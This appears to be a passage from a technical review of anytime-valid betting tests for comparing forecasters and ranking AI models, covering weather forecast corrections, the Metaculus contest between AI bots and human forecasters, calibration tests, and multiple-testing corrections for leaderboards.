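The third experiment uses rain forecasts for Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich airports, which Henzi and Ziegel had already analysed. Weather services run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions, and statisticians then correct the resulting set of forecasts for known biases. The experiment compares three correction methods:

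- IDR assumes little more than that higher forecasts go with more rain
- HCLR fits a specific curve and also uses the spread between the model runs
- the reduced HCLR leaves out the spread

In the table, the Brier scores, the Diebold–Mariano p-values and the e-values for the strong null hypothesis come from Henzi and Ziegel, and the e-values for the weak one come from Choe and Ramdas. All are for forecasts one day ahead, and each comparison tests whether the method named first is better.

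| Comparison | Brier scores | Diebold–Mariano p-value | Strong null e-value | Weak null e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels, IDR and reduced HCLR | 0.107, 0.118 | below 0.0001 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Brussels, HCLR and reduced HCLR | 0.117, 0.118 | 0.070 | over 100 | 1.1 |
| Frankfurt, IDR and reduced HCLR | 0.109, 0.114 | 0.021 | over 100 | 1.3 |
| Frankfurt, HCLR and reduced HCLR | 0.111, 0.114 | below 0.0001 | over 100 | over 100 |
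| London, HCLR and reduced HCLR | 0.138, 0.139 | 0.372 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Zurich, HCLR and reduced HCLR | 0.108, 0.110 | 0.0003 | 61.7 | over 100 |

In the second and third rows, the strong and weak nulls lead to opposite conclusions. In Brussels, the spread between model runs made HCLR better on some days, and the strong null e-value is over 100. But the average improvement was only 0.001, and neither the weak null e-value nor the Diebold–Mariano test confirms it. The strong null e-value therefore doesn't prove that HCLR forecasts better overall.

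In the Frankfurt rows, IDR had a bigger average lead over the reduced HCLR (0.005) than the full HCLR did (0.003), but only the full HCLR's lead was established. This is probably because the two HCLR versions usually give similar forecasts, so their score differences vary little, which makes a small lead easier to establish. Similarly, two models that rarely disagree can be told apart with few questions. A lead can also stop being established as more data arrive. In Brussels, IDR was established as better than the reduced HCLR by 2012, lost that status from late 2012 to late 2015, and regained it in 2016.

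The Diebold–Mariano test detected Frankfurt's larger lead at the 5% level and the weak null test didn't, which suggests how much power a test loses by dropping the assumption of constant conditions and allowing checks at any time. Choe and Ramdas report a case where the loss was small, though the lead was sudden and large, which is easy for any test to detect. Two forecasters were level for about 7,000 rounds, then one pulled ahead sharply, and the anytime-valid p-values fell almost as soon as the ordinary ones.

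### Scores without an upper limit

The e-process for the weak null hypothesis needs a limit on how far one result can move the score difference. Differences in Brier score stay between −1 and 1, but differences in logarithmic score have no limit. If an event happens, a model that gave it a probability of 0.0001 gets a penalty of 9.2, and a model that gave it a probability of 0 gets an infinite penalty.

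Choe and Ramdas cap the penalty by replacing any probability below a small number ε with ε inside the logarithm. Their guarantee still holds, but the score is no longer proper. With ε = 0.01, a forecaster who believes an event has a 2% chance expects a penalty of 0.098 for reporting 2% and 0.092 for reporting 0. The evaluator can avoid this by first raising forecasts below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowering those above 0.99 to 0.99, then applying the usual logarithmic score. With this method, a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. Under both methods, the score differences can reach 4.6, so the stake has to be correspondingly small.

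Another solution is the Winkler score, which divides A's advantage over B on each event by the advantage A would have if the outcome favoured A. If A forecasts 0.6 and B forecasts 0.8, the logarithmic version gives 1 if the event doesn't happen and −0.288/0.693 = −0.42 if it does. The score is never above 1, however extreme the forecasts, but it has no lower limit. The upper limit is enough for a one-sided test to show that A is worse. In the baseball data, Choe and Ramdas used it to show that FiveThirtyEight was also worse than the betting odds under the logarithmic score, with an e-value above 10,000. However, because the divisor varies between events, the average Winkler score can favour a different model from the average logarithmic score.

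Henzi and Ziegel's e-value works with the logarithmic score because it applies the same rescaling, dividing by m on every event. The logarithmic score causes difficulty only for the question about averages. Choe and Ramdas describe an approximate confidence sequence that can be used as a last resort. It needs no strict limit but reaches its stated error rate only as results accumulate.

### Outcomes that arrive late

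When forecasts are for five days ahead, the evaluator places four more bets before the first outcome arrives. Multiplying wealth from one bet to the next assumes that each bet is fair given all earlier results. That assumption can fail here because the evaluator places the second bet before seeing the first result, and rain on one day makes rain on the next more likely.

Henzi and Ziegel split the forecasts into separate streams. With a lag of five days, the first stream holds the forecasts from days 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second holds those from days 2, 7 and 12 onward at the same interval. Within a stream, each outcome is known before the next bet. The evaluator multiplies wealth within each stream and averages the five totals. The average is valid however strongly the streams depend on one another.

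An evaluator who stops cannot cancel bets that are still open, so to reject the null hypothesis at that point, they must assume that every open bet loses. If the worst outcome for any of them multiplies wealth by 0.667, the cutoff rises from 20 to 30. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, the e-values had less power than the Diebold–Mariano test even for forecasts one step ahead, and the difference grew at lags of two and three.

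The loss is much larger for averages. If B is no better overall, it must be no better in at least one stream, but perhaps in only one, so Choe and Ramdas have to use the stream with the least wealth. In Brussels, the weak null e-value for IDR against the reduced HCLR fell from over 100 for one-day forecasts to 0.2 for two-day forecasts, although IDR still had the better average Brier score, 0.119 against 0.125. They offer a compromise hypothesis, that B is no better on average within any stream, which lets the evaluator average the streams again. This gave an e-value of 1.7 for the two-day Brussels forecasts. They left a confidence sequence for delayed forecasts as an open problem.

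### A contest between AI and human forecasters

These complications all arise in FutureEval, a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. AI bots and professional human forecasters put probabilities on the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. In the spring 2026 season, a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professionals both answered 99 questions. Metaculus picked the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 could not get a bot onto the team. The bots' score minus the professionals' was −1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

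Metaculus used a one-sided t-test, a fixed-sample test of whether an average differs from zero, and got a p-value of 0.247. For the summer season, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a two-sided p-value of 0.935.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Significant lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no |
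| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The t-test suits a contest that ends on a fixed date, whatever the standings. Someone who wanted to follow the standings and announce a winner early would need a betting test, which would be slow. Suppose that a difference of 1 in the logarithmic score is worth 100 points, as on Metaculus's usual scale, and that forecasters may give any probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. A single yes-or-no question can then move the difference by up to 691 points, although the spring interval implies that the typical movement was about 18. As in the poker games, the stakes must be tiny to allow for the largest possible movement. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points over 93 questions, which was clearly significant by the t-test. Choe and Ramdas's e-process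 would have ended with a wealth below 4, and the simpler bet with a constant stake would have ended below 15.

The choice of null hypothesis matters here too. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and led on numerical ones, though the samples were small. Each team is probably better at something, so a test of the strong null hypothesis might eventually reject it in both directions, and we would have to compare average performance to tell which team is ahead.

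The questions also resolved at irregular times between January and May, so the method of separate streams, which assumes a fixed delay, does not fit. The evaluator could instead bet in the order the questions resolve, which is valid if the questions are unrelated. If several depend on the same event, such as a stock market crash, the early outcomes change the chances on the later ones, and the bets are no longer fair to forecasts made before the crash. Averaging the bets over a season avoids this problem, but a 20-point lead would then raise wealth by only about 3%.

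More questions would help, but confirming a 1.25-point lead with that much variation takes about 1,300 questions, or 13 seasons of 99, even with an ideal stake and no limit on its size. Metaculus warns that its inconclusive result is not evidence of a tie. Claims of equality, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a rival contest, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, need the same caution. Such a claim needs an interval around zero that is narrow enough to exclude any lead that would matter. The spring interval excludes a lead of more than 5 points for the professionals or 2.4 points for the bots.

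## Which of two models is better calibrated?

A better score can come from better calibration or from sharper forecasts, so the tests in the last section don't show which model is better calibrated. Betting can check one model's calibration directly, but comparing the calibration of two models is harder.

### A bet on one model's probabilities

If a model's probabilities are right, y − p averages zero and no bet on it can expect to profit. The bounded-mean bet from earlier therefore tests calibration, with p in place of m:

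Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(yₙ − pₙ))

A negative stake is a bet that the model is overconfident. As before, betting as if the true chance were q multiplies wealth by q/p after a right answer and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a wrong one.

The evaluator knows p before grading the answer, so the stake can depend on it. Suppose a model states 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95 equally often. At the three lower levels it is right as often as it says, but at 0.95 it is right only 85% of the time. An evaluator who uses the same stake for every question can exploit only the average gap of 2.5 percentage points, and needs about 1,700 questions to reach a wealth of 20 even with the best such stake. An evaluator who bets only on the answers at 0.95, as if the true chance of a right answer were 0.85, multiplies wealth by 0.89 after each right answer and by 3 after each wrong one. Reaching 20 then takes about 43 of those answers,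 or 170 questions in total.

Usually the evaluator doesn't know which of a model's stated probabilities are off and has to learn this from the data. In *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022) use past answers to estimate how often the model is right at each stated probability, assuming only that this frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. They bet as if this corrected probability were the true one. The logarithm of the final wealth is then the total improvement in logarithmic score from replacing the stated probabilities with the corrected ones.

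The test is an alternative to the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common check of medical prediction models. That test sorts forecasts into bins, usually ten, and compares the expected and observed numbers of events in each. The result can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Henzi and colleagues got p-values from 0 to 0.91 for one method's predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan by using different reasonable choices. Their test gave clear evidence that the original model was miscalibrated, but in simulations it had less power than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

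The final wealth also depends on the order of the questions. When a finished dataset has no natural order, the evaluator may average the wealth over many random orders, but may not pick the most favourable one. The average is valid only for the finished dataset, so an evaluator who wants to stop early has to bet in a single order.

The stake can also depend on anything else the evaluator knows before grading. Suppose a model states 0.8 for every answer and is right on 90% of history questions and 70% of law questions, with equal numbers of each. The model is calibrated in the usual sense, so no bet based only on the stated probability has a positive expected profit. An evaluator who also looks at the subject, and bets as if the true chances were 0.9 and 0.7, reaches a wealth of 20 after about 90 questions.

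### Forecasts of a quantity

Some forecasts give a whole distribution for a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) tests these with the probability integral transform, which is the probability the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the actual one. If a forecast gives a 90% chance of at most 20 degrees and the temperature is exactly 20, the transform is z = 0.9. When forecasts are calibrated, z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Forecasts that are too narrow produce too many values near 0 and 1, forecasts that are too wide produce too many in the middle, and biased forecasts shift the values to one side.

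Any nonnegative payoff curve over z with an area of 1 under it is a fair bet against calibration. A bettor who suspects overconfidence could use 1/(π√(z(1 − z))), which pays 0.64 at z = 0.5 and 2.27 at z = 0.02 or 0.98. Arnold and colleagues choose the next curve from past values of z, either by fitting a beta distribution, which has two parameters and can slope, bulge or dip in the middle, or by smoothing the past values without assuming a shape. They also hold back part of the money each time, because a payoff of zero on the full amount would leave nothing to bet.

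They compared the power of these bets with that of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard fixed-sample test of whether values follow a given distribution. Outcomes followed a bell curve, and the forecasts got its centre, its spread or both wrong by varying amounts. Each of the 5,000 runs had up to 360 outcomes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better at detecting a wrong centre, and the bets were better at detecting a wrong spread. The beta bets usually beat the smoothed ones, though by less in larger samples.

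Overall, the betting tests had similar power to the standard ones when the bettor could reject as soon as wealth reached 20, but lower power when the bettor looked only at the final wealth.

The case study covers 22 German weather stations and forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rain up to three days ahead. Arnold and colleagues corrected the forecasts for known errors using data from 2002 to 2008, then tested them on data from 2009 to early 2014. They used the first year of the test data only to learn the first payoff curve. The running wealth often revealed problems that the overall picture hid:

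- For one-day temperature forecasts on the island of Helgoland, wealth usually grew in the first half of each year but not in the second. The forecasts were biased only from January to June.
- For wind gusts in Schwerin, the values of z over the whole period looked almost evenly spread, and the final wealth was close to zero. But at the end of 2011 wealth had stood above 10 million. The forecasts were biased throughout, and the bias then changed direction, so the errors cancelled out overall and the bettor's learned curve began to lose money.
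- For rain in Mannheim two days ahead, wealth rose steadily to 100,000 because the forecasts were consistently too narrow.

In Schwerin, the evaluator can reject calibration based on the 2011 peak in wealth, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest wealth reached. A fixed-sample test at the end of the period might not have rejected it.

When outcomes arrive late, Arnold and colleagues split the forecasts into streams, as in the last section, but use a different stopping rule. They average the highest wealth each stream has reached and raise the cutoff from 20 to 20 × e × log h, where h is the delay and e is Euler's number. The cutoff is 38 for forecasts two steps ahead and 135 for twelve steps ahead.

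### Errors that a coarse audit misses

In Schwerin, errors in opposite directions cancelled over time. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) studies quantile forecasts whose errors cancel across situations. An example is a sales forecast that should cover demand on 70% of days. Let y be 1 if sales are at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. The earlier bet on y − p then applies, with p = 0.7 every day.

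The stake is a weighted sum of features, such as whether a promotion is running, and the method adjusts the weights after each result. The learned weights also show which features expose the errors. If the errors cancel out given everything the bettor can see, the expected log wealth is never positive, whatever the stakes. An auditor with little information therefore keeps the false-alarm guarantee but has no power to detect such errors.

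In the first of three kinds of experiment, Antonov and colleagues simulated results with the right average frequency, but each day's result depended on the one before. Over 1,460 days and 50 runs per setting, a bettor with a single stake typically rejected only near the end or not at all. A bettor who could see the previous result rejected quickly in many settings. In the second kind, they gave the bettors correct forecasts for 1,000 simulated sales series, and the false positive rate stayed close to 5%.

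The third tested Chronos-2, a widely used forecasting model, on sales from 1,115 stores of the Rossmann chain, with a median of 391 days per store. Bettors who saw only the past results rarely rejected calibration at the middle quantiles. Those who also knew about promotions, or whether the day was a Saturday, rejected it far more often. Chronos-2 had received all of this information too and could have used it. Another forecasting model, Moirai-2, had substantially higher rejection rates. Adding features didn't always help, because a bettor with the single most informative feature could detect a problem sooner than one who had to learn many weights.

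The simple test can fail when sales are small whole numbers. If a shop sells nothing on 60% of days and one item on the rest, the correct 0.7 quantile is one item, but sales are at or below it every day, not just on 70% of days. The bettor would conclude that a correct forecast is wrong. Antonov and colleagues solve this by placing separate bets that the forecasts are too high and too low, then averaging the wealth from the two.

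### When nobody knows the answers

Calibration tests normally need graded answers, which may arrive late or never. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows that logically related questions can sometimes expose miscalibration without graded answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 that an article is about sport and, asked separately, 0.4 that it isn't. A bettor sells one ticket on each statement at those prices, and each ticket pays 1 if its statement is true. The bettor collects 1.2 and pays out 1, whatever the article is about.

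If this happens on average over many articles, the model can't be calibrated on both questions, since the true frequencies add up to 1. The average error over the two questions is at least half the excess, here 0.1.

But a model can give incoherent answers and still be calibrated. Suppose half of the articles are about sport, and the model always gives the correct answer, 0 or 1, to the first question and 0.5 to the second. The two probabilities add up to 0.5 or 1.5, but the answers to each question are calibrated. An auditor who used the average incoherence as the calibration error would report 0.25 instead of 0.

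Kato avoids this by letting the stake on each question depend only on the model's answer to that question. The stake must also change gradually with the answer, so that rounding doesn't change the result abruptly. Because the true answer is unknown, the method counts the smallest profit d over all possible true answers. To test whether the error is at most τ, it multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(d − τ). The largest τ it rejects is a lower bound on the calibration error that holds at every moment, called a certificate.

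Kato tested four systems on two text-classification datasets, AG News (four topics) and DBpedia-14 (14 categories). For each text, a system answered 12 or 47 related questions. Kato registered the seven main tests in advance and set the cutoff for each at 140, to keep the chance of any false certificate below 5%. The table gives the certified minimum error, averaged over the questions.

| System | AG News | DBpedia-14 |
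|---|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial decision model | 0.029 | not run after a pilot |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the model Eikos-4B is based on | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| A classifier built on DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.032 |

The certificates first rose above zero after 170 to 1,580 texts. They were between half and nine tenths as large as the errors Kato estimated from the true answers. A simpler method with constant stakes did about as well on most of the streams, so learning a stake for each level of confidence added little here.

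These figures can't rank the systems by calibration. A model whose answers are always coherent gets a certificate of zero, however wrong its probabilities are, so Jev could have a larger true error than Qwen3.5-4B. The method also doesn't show which question's probabilities are wrong, or which model is wrong when two models answer the same question. If model A always gives an event a probability of 0.9 and model B always gives it 0.6, their errors add up to at least 0.3, but the answers alone don't show whether A, B or both are wrong.

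### Why a larger e-value does not settle the comparison

With graded answers, testing two models separately and comparing the final wealths can make the better-calibrated model look worse. Suppose A states 0.98 on every question and is right 93% of the time, while B states 0.6 and is right half the time. A's probabilities are off by 5 points and B's by 10, but after 300 questions an ideal bettor multiplies its starting wealth by about 120,000 against A and only about 460 against B. The evidence against A is stronger because wrong answers should be very rare at 0.98, so each extra one greatly increases the bettor's wealth.

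Which model is worse also depends on the measure. B loses more through miscalibration under the Brier score, but A loses more under the logarithmic score. Wealth against a miscalibrated model also grows with the number of questions. If a model states 0.7 and is right 65% of the time, an ideal bettor has about 18 after 500 questions and over 100,000 after 2,000, although the model's calibration is the same. A bettor who chooses stakes or features poorly can miss a large error. Dividing the wealth won against one model by the wealth won against the other doesn't help, because the expected value of the ratio can exceed 1 even when both models are calibrated. Arnold and colleagues also state that their tests don't indicate the relative performance of competing methods.

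The closest thing to a side-by-side comparison is *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026), which tested several models' forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, from one to twelve months ahead. Simple models, such as one that expects inflation to stay the same, were generally well calibrated. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast inflation together with other economic series, tended to be overconfident, especially during the financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. But Grob and colleagues tested the calibration of each model on its own and measured accuracy separately, so they have no error guarantee for the claim that one model is better calibrated than another.

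### Why calibration error is hard to bet on

Evaluators often summarise calibration as a single number, the binned calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated probability, find the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and average the sizes of the gaps. The result is not an average of losses on individual questions. If a bin has ten answers at 0.7 and seven are right, its error is 0, and turning one right answer into a wrong one raises it to 0.1. If eight are right, the same change lowers the error from 0.1 to 0. Because the effect of one answer depends on the others in its bin, a question has no loss of its own, and there is no score difference dₙ to bet on.

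The binned error is also biased upwards in small samples. For a perfectly calibrated model, it averages about 0.11 over ten answers given at 0.7 confidence, and about 0.01 over 1,000. A model that spreads its answers over more bins may therefore look worse only because each bin holds fewer of them.

Tiny changes in the probabilities can also change the error a lot. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to two equally common kinds of event, one that always happens and one that never does. Its error is 0. If it instead gives 0.501 to the first and 0.499 to the second, and 0.5 is the boundary between two bins, its error jumps to 0.499. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes the usual way to test calibration with such a measure, which is to collect a sample of fixed size, calculate the error of the whole sample, and compare it with a threshold.

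### What score differences can show

Differences in a proper score are easy to bet on, but they reflect both calibration and sharpness. In the first section's table, one model assigned 0.7 to every question, was calibrated, and had a Brier score of 0.210. Suppose a rival assigns 0.95 to ten questions and gets nine right, then assigns 0.6 to another ten and gets five right. The rival is overconfident at both levels, but its Brier score is 0.176. Miscalibration adds only 0.006 to that score, much less than the rival gains by separating easy questions from hard ones. A bet on score differences would correctly show that the rival is better overall, but not that it is better calibrated.

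*Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes forecasting procedures that beat a given forecaster's Brier score by at least that forecaster's calibration error, without losing its expertise. An evaluator could use this idea to compare only the calibration of models A and B. Before each question, they correct both models' probabilities using past results, and afterwards they record how much each correction improved the Brier score. For each question, they can bet on the difference between the two improvements, using a constant stake. If the bet succeeds, A gains more from correction than B. This means A is worse calibrated only if the two corrections are equally good, because a model whose errors are hard to learn will seem better calibrated than it is.

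No published method appears to test directly, with an anytime-valid guarantee, whether one model is better calibrated than another. Antonov and colleagues call a head-to-head comparison of forecasters a natural extension and leave it for future work.

In the meantime, evaluators can use the confidence sequences from earlier to bound each model's calibration error and compare the bounds. Suppose both models always state 0.7, but A is right 60% of the time and B 70%. The evaluator builds a 97.5% confidence sequence for each model's accuracy and keeps asking questions until the smallest error consistent with A's sequence is larger than the largest error consistent with B's. This takes about 1,300 questions, compared with about 130 to show only that A is miscalibrated. If the models' probabilities spread over ten bins, each bin needs its own interval, and the comparison takes well over 10,000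 questions.

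## How can many models be ranked at once?

Twenty models make 190 pairs. Each pair needs two tests, one for whether A is better than B and one for whether B is better than A, so a full ranking involves 380 null hypotheses. If the models were all equally accurate and every test used its full 5% error allowance, the evaluator would make 19 false claims on average. These tend to cluster, because a run of questions that happens to suit one model raises its score against all 19 other models at once.

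The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated error rate by the number of hypotheses. With 380 hypotheses and a 5% error rate, each claim needs a wealth of 380/0.05 = 7,600 instead of 20. Each false claim then has a probability of at most 0.05/380, so the probability of making at least one is at most 380 times that, or 5%, however the tests depend on one another.

The length of a test grows only with the logarithm of the cutoff, so raising the cutoff from 20 to 7,600 makes a test about three times as long. If B wins 65% of its disagreements with A, a test with an ideal stake needs about 196 disagreements instead of 66. With 100 models the cutoff rises to 198,000, but each comparison needs only about 36% more disagreements than with 20 models.

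### Two limits on false claims

The Bonferroni correction caps the family-wise error rate, the chance of making even one false claim. Gao and colleagues use this standard for a leaderboard drawn as a graph. An arrow connects one model to another only when the evidence shows a lead larger than a preset margin, and pairs without an arrow remain undecided.

A looser standard is the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. The e-BH procedure, which Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas published in 2022, caps this rate for e-values. The evaluator sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kα), and makes the top k claims. For 380 hypotheses and a 5% limit, the cutoffs are:

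| Number of claims | Wealth that each claim needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7,600 |
| 10 | 760 |
| 100 | 76 |
| 190 | 40 |

If the procedure makes k claims, each has an e-value of at least 380/(0.05k), so 1/k is at most 0.05/380 times that e-value. Each false claim therefore adds 1/k, or at most 0.05/380 times its own e-value, to the share of false claims. There are at most 380 true null hypotheses, each with an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected share of false claims is at most 0.05.

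This argument only adds up expected values, so, like averaging e-values, it holds however strongly the quantities depend on each other. This matters on a leaderboard because all the comparisons share the same questions. The corresponding procedure for p-values, Benjamini–Hochberg, requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Otherwise, its cutoffs for 380 hypotheses have to be divided by about 6.5.

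Evaluators can apply e-BH whenever they decide to stop, as long as they use each gambler's current wealth, not its past peak. In *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing*, Xu, Wang and Ramdas extend the approach to testers who use earlier results to choose which hypothesis to collect data on next.

For a leaderboard, however, the false discovery rate can be misleading. Strong models are easy to tell from weak ones, and 150 true claims of that sort allow about eight false ones. All eight could be about the leading models, the ones most readers want to know about. The family-wise limit is safer for a published ranking, while the false discovery rate suits a developer screening many candidates who will test the ones that pass again.

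### Rankings from votes

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SERPANT, a method that ranks models from the votes on preference leaderboards. Whenever you stop, the chance that it has made any false claim about which model is better is at most α. For each ordered pair, SERPANT tests the hypothesis that the first model is no more likely than the second to win a vote, using the same even-odds bet as for a discordant question. With M models, it declares the first model better once the wealth from that bet reaches M(M − 1)/α, which is 7,600 for 20 models at α = 0.05. If the votes establish that A beats B and that B beats C, SERPANT adds that A beats C without further votes.

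Many pairs can be settled with few votes, but a few pairs need thousands. With an ideal stake, reaching 7,600 takes about 70 votes if people prefer the better model 75% of the time, 440 votes at 60%, and 11,000 at 52%. SERPANT therefore stops collecting votes on a pair once the evidence is strong enough, and a tournament-style rule uses past results to send new votes to the models that are hardest and most important to tell apart. The guarantee still holds when pairs are chosen this way, because the next vote is a fair bet under the null hypothesis whatever results led to the pairing. However, the method assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one population. An extension identifies the top k models without ranking them against each other, which saves more votes.

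Public leaderboards instead give each model a rating. Chatbot Arena, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described when it had collected over 240,000 votes, made this kind of ranking popular for language models. Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, change after every vote. The expected chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings, so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes and a 20-point lead about 53%. After the vote, A's rating moves by a fixed step times the difference between the result and this expected chance. Recent votes therefore count for more than earlier ones. If two models start level, the step is 32 points, and each wins one vote, the model that won the second vote finishes about three points ahead. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, list such inconsistent rankings among the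 problems of using Elo for language models.

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula but finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. It can also compare two models that were never compared directly, through opponents they share, so it often needs fewer votes than separate tests. But it assumes that a single number describes each model. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of the votes. Bradley–Terry rates all three as equal, whereas direct tests would eventually find all three preferences. SERPANT's transitive step would also be wrong in this case, because it would infer from the first two results that A beats C.

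*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also assumes that each model has one hidden quality, and uses this assumption to choose which pair to compare next. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) let a model's quality vary with the prompt in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*. They warn that someone who treats a rating as exact may choose a model because of a lead that is only noise.

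LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, now publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's best estimate and calls two models tied if their ranges overlap. In its example, four models could have been first. It previously showed only the optimistic end of the range, which gave high ranks to models whose scores were very uncertain. The ranges are a clear improvement, but ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for one planned check, so a reader who keeps checking until two ranges separate is more likely to be misled by chance than the intervals' error rate implies.

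### Ruling out whole orderings

The Bonferroni correction treats the 380 hypotheses as if any combination of them could be true. But if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. Khosravi and Huo use this logic for models that answer the same benchmark questions. Their method starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties (13 orderings for three models), and discards the ones that the results contradict.

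The ordering "A above B above C" contradicts the claims that B is better than A, that C is better than A and that C is better than B. If the ordering is correct, bets on all three claims are fair or unfavourable, and so is their average. The method discards an ordering when the average wealth from bets on the claims it contradicts reaches 20, and reports only what all the remaining orderings agree on. A report can be false only if the method discards the true ordering, which happens at most 5% of the time.

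Suppose the wealth is 90 for "A is better than B", 90 for "A is better than C", and 0 for the other four claims. The Bonferroni cutoff for three models is 120, so none of the claims would pass it. But every ordering that does not put A alone in first place denies claims whose average wealth is at least 22.5. The average is lowest for orderings that tie A with one rival and put the other last, since they deny four claims and only one of those has any wealth. All these averages exceed the cutoff of 20, so we can discard every such ordering and conclude that A is the best model.

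The gain over Bonferroni is modest in practice. Khosravi and Huo gave the same wealths to their test and to SERPANT's rule of Bonferroni plus transitivity. In simulations with six models, their test established about 7% more of the true differences after 500 questions, but at most 3% more by 4,000. Eight models have 545,835 possible orderings, so for larger groups Khosravi and Huo use an integer program (an optimisation over whole numbers), which took about eight seconds per run for 20 models. The choice of stake mattered more than the correction. With six models whose accuracies ranged from 50% to 60%, the test established 7 of the 15 differences after 20,000 questions with a constant stake of 0.25, and 14 with a mixture of stakes.

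In the simulation of six equal models from the first section, their test made a false statement in 1.6% of runs. They also replayed recorded answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results, for the 20 highest-scoring models:

| Benchmark | Differences established halfway through | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 99% |
| HellaSwag | 49% | 96% |
| GSM8K | 22% | 96% |
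| TruthfulQA | 17% | 82% |
| WinoGrande | 2% | 85% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0% | 82% |

The final figures are so high because the claims concern only the questions in each benchmark. As with the finite-benchmark bet for two models, the evidence grows quickly once few questions remain.

An evaluator may also stop running a model once the question about it is settled. Deciding which of 395 models were in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the computing needed for a full run, since most models were far from third place. When a model drops out, the wealth in each of its bets stays at its current value. Freezing the wealth at its past peak instead could break the family-wise guarantee.

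An evaluator who needs only the top group can skip the full ranking. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) treats every possible top group as a separate hypothesis. There are 3,003 ways to pick five models out of 15, but the wealth against each group needs to reach only 20 to reject it. This threshold is enough because the method can return a wrong group only if it rejects the one correct group.

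Their bets also concentrate on the comparisons where past results contradict the hypothesis. Suppose A, B and C have scored 0.80, 0.51 and 0.49 so far, and the hypothesis is that A and C are the top two. The only contradiction is that B is ahead of C, so the next bet is on B's score minus C's. Averaging over all the claims that the hypothesis denies would also put money on B beating A, which looks very unlikely.

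On six benchmarks with 15 models, finding the top five this way took 41% to 47% fewer questions than Khosravi and Huo's method. Testing only whether one model belonged to the top group took 35% to 54% fewer. Kuang and Xia also let the evaluator skip a model when the next question can't help place it, and resume testing it if its placement becomes uncertain again. With skipping, finding the top five took 36% to 38% fewer model runs than with dropping models permanently.

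### The set of models that might be best

Sometimes the evaluator wants only to know which models could still be the best. In 2011 the econometrician Peter Hansen and colleagues introduced the model confidence set, which contains the best models with a stated probability and grows or shrinks with the strength of the data. Their version assumes a fixed sample size and stable performance. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, make it valid at every moment. They distinguish three meanings of "best", all in terms of expected loss, where lower is better:

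- A strongly superior model has an expected loss no higher than any rival's on every single occasion.
- A uniformly weakly superior model has had an average expected loss no higher than any rival's at every moment so far and will continue to.
- A weakly superior model has the lowest average expected loss up to the present moment, and may lose that position later.

The first two extend the strong and weak nulls from the comparison of two forecasters. There may be no model that satisfies them, in which case the guarantee is empty, because excluding every model does not count as an error. There is always at least one weakly superior model.

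For the first two meanings, the evaluator bets against a model in a comparison with each of its rivals and averages the resulting wealth. This average measures the evidence that the model is not among the best. To correct for testing every model, the evaluator then takes each possible group of other models, averages the model's evidence with the evidence against each member of the group, and keeps the smallest average. The method excludes the model if that average reaches 1/α.

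Suppose four models have evidence of 60, 30, 4 and 0.5 against them, and the tolerated error rate is 10%, which makes the cutoff 10. Among all groups of models that include the first, the smallest average evidence is (60 + 4 + 0.5)/3 = 21.5. For the second model it is (30 + 4 + 0.5)/3 = 11.5, so both are excluded. For the third it is 2.25, so that model stays. Bonferroni's cutoff would be 40, which would exclude only the first model.

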